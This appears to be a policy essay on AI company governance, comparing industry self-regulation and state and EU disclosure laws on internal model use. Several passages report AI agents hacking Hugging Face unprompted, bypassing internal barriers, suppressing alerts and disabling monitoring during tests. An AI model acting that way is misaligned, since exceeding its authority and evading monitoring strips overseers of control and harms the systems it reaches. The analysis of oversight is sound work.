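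That majority may be less independent than it sounds. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three of the seven directors by itself, and shareholders elect another three in votes that the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on the nominating committee.

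The seven founders also have 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. They decide by majority, so no single founder has control, and they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive. But they would keep their votes after giving the money away. The arrangement gives Anthropic considerable protection against investors who want it to take more risks, but much less against the founders, and limiting outside shareholders' votes removes one group that could have restrained the founders.

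Even without votes, investors can put pressure on Anthropic, because it needs their money to pay for chips. It raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company has warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit status could make some investors value its shares less.

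Independent directors could object to the leaders' plans. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, but it is useful only if staff tell it what is happening. A board may also be unable to enforce its decisions in a crisis. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within days.

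Employees can be powerful, though they may use that power to defend a leader. They can also refuse work, alert outsiders or resign. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started a company with a different approach to safety, which also gave OpenAI another strong competitor.

Speaking out while staying in the job can be harder. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, the rig's operator surveyed the crew, and about 46 per cent thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions.

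### What happened when other industries policed themselves

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members adopted more than 100 management practices covering areas such as pollution, accidents and worker safety. They agreed to reduce waste, for example, but not by any specific amount. Companies assessed their own progress, and by 2000 the industry association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules.

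King and Lenox tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the emissions expected from a plant of its size and type. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and they improved no faster than companies that stayed out. Some analyses found that members improved more slowly, but this result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half, so a lack of room for improvement does not fully explain why members improved no faster.

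In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached the harsher conclusion that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. The programme seems to have worked better against accidents, though estimates of the effect vary greatly. Companies may have had more reason to prevent accidents because they lose workers, equipment and production in them, while their neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution.

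The programme made certification by outside inspectors compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may achieve little if inspectors check a company's procedures rather than its results.

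American nuclear operators built a much tougher system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every plant about every two years. According to the oil spill commission, a team of around 20 people, some of them from other operators, spends two weeks on site and several more weeks preparing and writing up the inspection. INPO then grades each plant from 1 to 5 and announces the grades at a private meeting of all the chief executives, where the head of a company with a 4 has to explain it.

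Poor grades also cost money, because the operators' joint insurer charges higher premiums for badly rated plants. The insurer would probably consider withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO. If INPO finds serious problems, it tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which can close the plant. In the 1980s, INPO inspectors found pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The regulator shut the plant down, an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

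King and Lenox suggest that such sanctions explain much of the difference between the two programmes. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In terms of the game, INPO makes carelessness easier to detect and increases the penalty for it. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Every operator of an American nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so its members' results can't be compared with those of non-members.

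Offshore oil shows how much companies' safety can depend on the law where they operate. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. Shell voluntarily used a stricter European approach to safety on its American rigs and promoted it to others. But the industry's trade association resisted attempts to make a similar system compulsory, and the US government required one only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

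Even INPO depends on companies' willingness to join. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's scheme for suppliers, though others may join later. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls INPO's inspections far more intrusive than the regulator's own, and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer official inspections. If fear of the regulator helped create that culture, fewer official inspections could weaken it.

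Frontier AI companies would find the system used by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) harder to copy. Nuclear operators could share safety lessons without helping a rival take their customers, but the details of an AI company's internal systems may be its most valuable secrets. Inspectors would need access to those systems and the backing of a regulator able to act on their findings. Nuclear operators also all wanted to avoid another accident, while an AI company's leaders may not mind becoming more powerful.

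## How voluntary commitments by AI companies have held up

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, and some of those promises have become inconvenient to keep. For each one, it helps to ask exactly what the company promised, who could check whether the company kept it, what the company did when keeping it became inconvenient, and what happened if the company broke it.

### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

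In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made eight commitments to the White House, including letting outside experts test models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. No official was responsible for checking compliance, and companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and graded the 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but never described how would also have scored zero, so the study measures disclosure better than conduct, but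 it does show that two years later the public could not tell whether most of these companies had kept that commitment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. They agreed to publish frontier safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. Most of the leading companies published something in time. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and then missed its own date for the final version, again without penalty. The promise did make such policies normal, which gave outsiders written commitments to hold companies to.

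### What the policies require when AI speeds up research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then strengthen its security. The upper level, "Critical", applies if AI can complete a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

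Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, also has two levels: a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates, and full automation of any of Google's AI research teams at a comparable cost. The revision extended safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach these levels, which matters for the argument about hidden systems.

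Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which is far below OpenAI's upper level. However, OpenAI's policy requires a halt at that upper level, while Anthropic's does not require one at any speed.

All three companies' commitments allow them to do less if their rivals do less. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind says its adoption of its own protocols may depend on what others do. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, published its *AI Safety Index*, in which experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

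### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's policy is the oldest of the three and the easiest to follow, because the company logs the changes on a public page (Anthropic, 2026). After the first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and listed four shortfalls. These included finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and dealt with the lateness by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It deserves credit for publishing lapses that outsiders were unlikely to find, but it was also the one that detected the breach, judged how serious it was and relaxed the rule.

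In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard meant for its more dangerous models. The standard already did not cover threats from highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. After the change, it did not cover threats from any sophisticated insiders, even though the concern about people using AI to gain power is largely about what insiders might do. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

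A much larger change followed in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 generally allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if its capabilities were well short of the next danger threshold or the stronger safeguards were in place. This rule applied regardless of what rivals did. The approach that replaced it, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps, separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

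Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The argument is serious, but Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. It dropped the promise because it expected keeping it to become too burdensome. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automated research.

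Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and aims to have outsiders review them. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects part of its board, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. It has also promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations wherever it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

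GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the commitments that remain unconditional. For automated research, Anthropic commits to pursue the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. Anthropic describes these as public goals it will grade itself against, "not hard commitments". Overall, Anthropic's revision gave the public more information but removed the rules most likely to constrain the company.

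### The pacing pledge of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents in which their models had reached external systems during tests.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, that break-in and the growing role of AI in building AI. Amodei used "pacing" to mean limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. He proposed three steps, and Anthropic immediately committed to one of them. It would let a team of embedded evaluators (outside reviewers with lasting, employee-like access) check whether it was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished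 products. The other two steps required the agreement of others, since they involved coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments.

Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI. Neither company had set a date, named a reviewer or agreed on publication terms, so the value of each pledge depended on future negotiations.

Amodei cited bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's staff, as a precedent. But bank supervisors work for the state, and a bank can't choose them, limit their visit to four months or bargain over what they tell the authorities.

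### The White House Accord

On 29 September, before either company had agreed terms with METR, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names the executives as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that others, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing.

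The signatories agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

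This is a sensible list, and the fourth layer at least provides a way for bad news to get past the chief executive. But the Accord has no deadlines, no penalties and no requirement to publish anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also has no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose its own. A company whose auditor found a serious fault could keep the report to itself without breaking the agreement.

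Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. That made the Accord easy to sign, but it also means the practices were not enough on their own, since the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed one of OpenAI's internal barriers.

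By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in outside evaluators. The other four signatories did not have to announce anything, so an outsider could not tell from a company's silence whether it had an auditor, was looking for one or had taken no action.

### Outsiders inside Anthropic

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. The choice was odd because evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company while having other significant business with it.

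The arrangement with METR is much stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published on 15 October, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

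Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. So the pledge came under pressure within a month, and public attention during the talks may have helped save it. The companies had some reason to fear leaks, since METR itself had reported two security incidents in 2026. In one of them, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models.

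Only METR has this level of access, the highest of three tiers that Anthropic has set up. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Having six people from one organisation inside is enough to meet the wording of Amodei's pledge, but it leaves the public dependent on that organisation's judgement.

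### Outsiders inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Outside testing was not new to the company. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. After the Hugging Face break-in it also let three outside researchers investigate, though they had only six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

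The clearest comparison is between METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. Apollo Research published the 2025 report on hidden AI systems.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI approves which staff they may talk to and can withhold material on security, technical or trade-secret grounds |
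| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two public reports |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR may dispute them in public | For confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the company's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. That right matters because the limits are tight. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined.

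METR's scope at OpenAI is narrower than at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is also planned. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

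Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees talk to each other and read those messages every day. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

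Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers OpenAI's chosen partners credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. The programme probably meets those commitments, because the Accord asks only for an independent evaluator. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI was describing its conduct by the standard of the Accord, a weaker pledge made 17 days after Altman's.

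OpenAI's four assessments, as announced, test for models that misbehave and for gaps in the defences against them. None covers how executives use the company's strongest internal models. METR's brief at Anthropic is broader because it includes checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, but that check can catch only what the commitments forbid.

### People who resigned

Employees have access that outside evaluators lack, and in the autumn of 2026 two left in protest. One of them, the researcher Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent,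 but judged the current models low-risk.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

Of the two departures, Robinson's reveals more about voluntary commitments, because the public learns whether OpenAI has followed its policy mainly from safety reports. But a resignation doesn't prove that a company broke a particular promise. It also removes someone who might have objected from inside.

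### Anthropic meets its own threshold

The November test of Anthropic's policy concerned automated research itself. Under version 3.4, the company can meet its threshold in either of two ways. Its models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or there might be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

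- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
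- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's position through three versions of the filing for its share sale. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. In a system card published a day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty,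 that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the system card concerned a single model and the filing concerned the company's whole trajectory.

Anthropic made the cautious choice by declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast. Benchmarks measure research that has already happened, so a company that waited for them would act late. Some people thought Anthropic was late anyway. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought from reading METR's assessment that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not done so by mid-July. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted the forecasts.

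Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of the decision from a document in which misleading statements carry legal penalties. A legal duty to investors seems to have led to a plainer account than the voluntary policy had, and it led to three updates in 15 days.

### What the policy then required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow anything. The policy commits it to five pieces of work:

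- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- systematic tests of the models' alignment, including study of their inner workings
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the participants in its public reward programme do
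- published risk reports on all of this, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer

Anthropic has already finished part of the list. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the testing goal for safeguards against biological weapons on 6 October, almost three months early. In February it had been only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic judged its own success by comparing its automated system with the reward programme's results from April to September.

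The log of all AI development could be a check on hidden misuse, since it covers people as well as machines. But if only senior managers can read it, they will see what everyone else is doing while their own activity stays hidden.

Anthropic addresses that problem only in its recommendations for the industry, which say that a developer at this threshold should show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require controls strong enough to bind every employee "up to and including the company's CEO". This is the policy's most important passage on the danger of people using AI to gain power, but Anthropic has not promised to follow it unilaterally. Competition explains well why a company would not halt training unilaterally, but less well why it would not restrict its own chief executive, which would slow research far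 less.

### Restraint that cost something

On 30 November, Amodei announced several steps that went beyond the policy. Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety and security were still not good enough. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

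Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 employees, some of them senior technical leaders, are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who moved earlier. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei says this number is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. The number also suggests that the model weights had been less secure than outsiders could have known.

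A six-week delay in training is a real sacrifice when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Anthropic made it in the same month it went public. This is the best evidence so far that a company can restrain itself when doing so hurts its business. The evidence is only Anthropic's account of its own conduct, although METR's staff would be able to notice if the training starts early.

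Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. If a company produced a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12 per cent, and the recommended wait would lengthen it by 50 to 75 per cent. Amodei said the period might grow.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause costs revenue and lowers the risk that criminals will misuse the models, but it does little to guard against hidden power unless internal use slows down too.

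Nobody had promised these measures in advance. Amodei calls them first steps towards voluntarily following the law he wants, and hopes to formalise them over time. Until then, the executives who chose the delay can end it. They chose it during lawsuits, Senate hearings and a federal investigation of the industry, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint was voluntary.

The promises that companies backed away from would have taken decisions away from their leaders. Anthropic's old rule would have bound the company whatever its rivals did, and Altman's pledge would have let outsiders see what employees see. Neither company faced a penalty for retreating. California sued OpenAI in November, but over the break-in and the safeguards that failed to prevent it. Companies have mostly kept promises to publish policies, run tests and invite reviewers on agreed terms, which cost money but leave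 the leaders in charge.

In January, Anthropic will decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin the training it has delayed. The company set the standard itself, and no outside body can overrule its decision.

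## What the law lets outsiders see inside AI companies

California already requires the largest frontier AI developers to report on risks from using their models internally, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act probably also covers models that companies keep in house. But none of these laws specifically requires a company to report how much AI is speeding up its research, which is what a regulator would most need to know at the start of an intelligence explosion.

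### The rules on internal use

The table compares California's SB 53, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with New York's amended law, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The European column draws on the AI Act as adopted in 2024 and Kwon and Casper's analysis of the Act and its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply.

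| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, if the model is at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; the strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", usually those above 10^25 operations |
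| Reports on internal use | Summary of any risk assessment, every three months or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the regulator must agree to a different schedule | A high-level safety framework; detailed reports when a model goes on the market |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
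| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on the type of incident |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who work on safety risks | None in the act | The EU's general whistleblower law |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

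In both states, a company must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party. The summaries about internal use are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Californian legislators had considered making more of this public but replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

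Both state laws give some legal force to companies' own safety policies. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages risks from internal use, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. But the company writes the framework and can legally change it at any time, even to weaken a commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

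California's maximum fine is small for companies of this size. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At its October 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in that much in less than seven minutes. But a European fine of 3 per cent of turnover could amount to billions.

### Risks the state laws leave out

California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

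If an executive told an obedient model to break into a regulator's email, the attack would probably fall outside this definition, because a person would be directing it and it might not injure anyone or damage property. Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government. A company could therefore fully comply with them without assessing whether its leaders, or a president, could use its internal models to gain power.

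California's whistleblower rules have the same limit. They protect staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when those staff report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Legislators dropped contractors from this protection. Other employees can report violations under the state's general whistleblower law, but a researcher who saw an executive misuse a model without breaking any law would have less protection. Large developers must share anonymous internal complaints every quarter with their officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing.

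### The first test of California's law

The Hugging Face break-in showed how narrow SB 53's reporting rules are. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because the law's definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is physically injured, and other harm only if a catastrophic risk has materialised.

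The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this depends on whether the agents used deception and how much danger they created, which the company itself judges first.

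In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to protect their systems throughout development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Diario TI instead describes the request as a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to the governor asked for state rules to match federal and international ones but did not mention SB 53.

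California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older law when he sued OpenAI in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition, and press accounts mention no claim under SB 53. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state's first yearly summary of reported incidents is due by January 2027.

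Bonta's investigation also shows how hard it is to get information from an unwilling company. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations. But an office that receives only summaries is unlikely to discover an unknown incident if a prosecutor with subpoena powers can struggle to get details of a famous one.

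### What New York adds

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Before developing or operating a frontier model in New York, a large company must file a statement with the new office, and it must renew the statement every two years. The statement must name the company, its contacts and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. The regulator will therefore know which companies to question, but not which internal models they have.

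The New York office can also write its own rules, and the act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it might be able to ask for figures on automated research without a new law. It can also share summaries about internal use with other parts of government. SB 53 expressly lets California's officials pass on incident and whistleblower reports, but does not mention these summaries.

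The main weakness of New York's act is its geographic reach. A company that developed and ran a model entirely in other states could argue that the act did not apply to it. That argument would be much weaker if even one researcher used the model from an office in Manhattan.

### How far the European rules reach

Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act covers more of companies' internal use of AI than it may appear to. They rely partly on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote the Apollo report on hidden AI systems. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use". It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but on their reading, a company that uses AI to develop commercial products would not qualify for this exemption.

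The rules for the underlying models refer only to placing a model on the market. However, one of the Act's explanatory recitals treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system that goes into service. A model that does research inside a company normally needs tools, access to code and connections to other software, so it would probably count as part of such a system and therefore as on the market. No court has tested this reading.

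Kwon and Casper nevertheless conclude that, for a model used only internally, European regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, because the Code of Practice requires a detailed report on capabilities and test results only when a model goes on the market. There is some tension between these two conclusions, since the detailed report should also be due if internal use counts as placing a model on the market. If the Commission clearly ruled that it does, regulators would learn more about internal models than any provision of the American laws requires companies to disclose.

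The Act also requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the conditions for systemic risk. The same disputed question determines whether this covers a model that a company never plans to sell. None of these duties applies without some connection to Europe, so they might not cover a model used only in California.

### Six months of secret research

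Suppose a Californian company with a small research office in New York starts using a much stronger model in February 2027. It uses the model only to automate its own research and keeps it secret for six months. The table shows what the law would require the company to tell each regulator.

| Time | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Nothing | Nothing about the model; the company is already on the register | Possibly that a model has crossed the compute threshold |
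| After three months | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | Probably nothing new |
| After six months | Second summary | Second summary | Probably nothing new |
| If the model causes a critical incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Incident report, if the Act applies |
| If the company releases the model | Public report | Public report | Detailed report, if the company sells it in the EU |

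A truthful summary could conclude that the risk of catastrophe was low without mentioning that research had become three times as fast. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but faster research is not itself a catastrophic risk under the law. The law also doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services a right to the underlying data. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to rely on companies' expertise while government bodies check their claims. Kwon and Casper, however, found no mechanism in either state law for independently checking the summaries.

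The company could also dispute when its duties began. Its framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" in house, but neither state law defines the word. A research model may go from experiment to indispensable tool with no clear date when extensive use began. The company also decides which changes to a model are important enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day. By March its abilities could be quite different, though no single change seemed important.

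Three months is also a long time in an intelligence explosion. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating case, software improves about 15-fold in the three months up to the ninth doubling. A regulator could read an accurate summary of a company's model and not receive the next one until after the company had gained a commanding lead.

### Federal attempts to override state law

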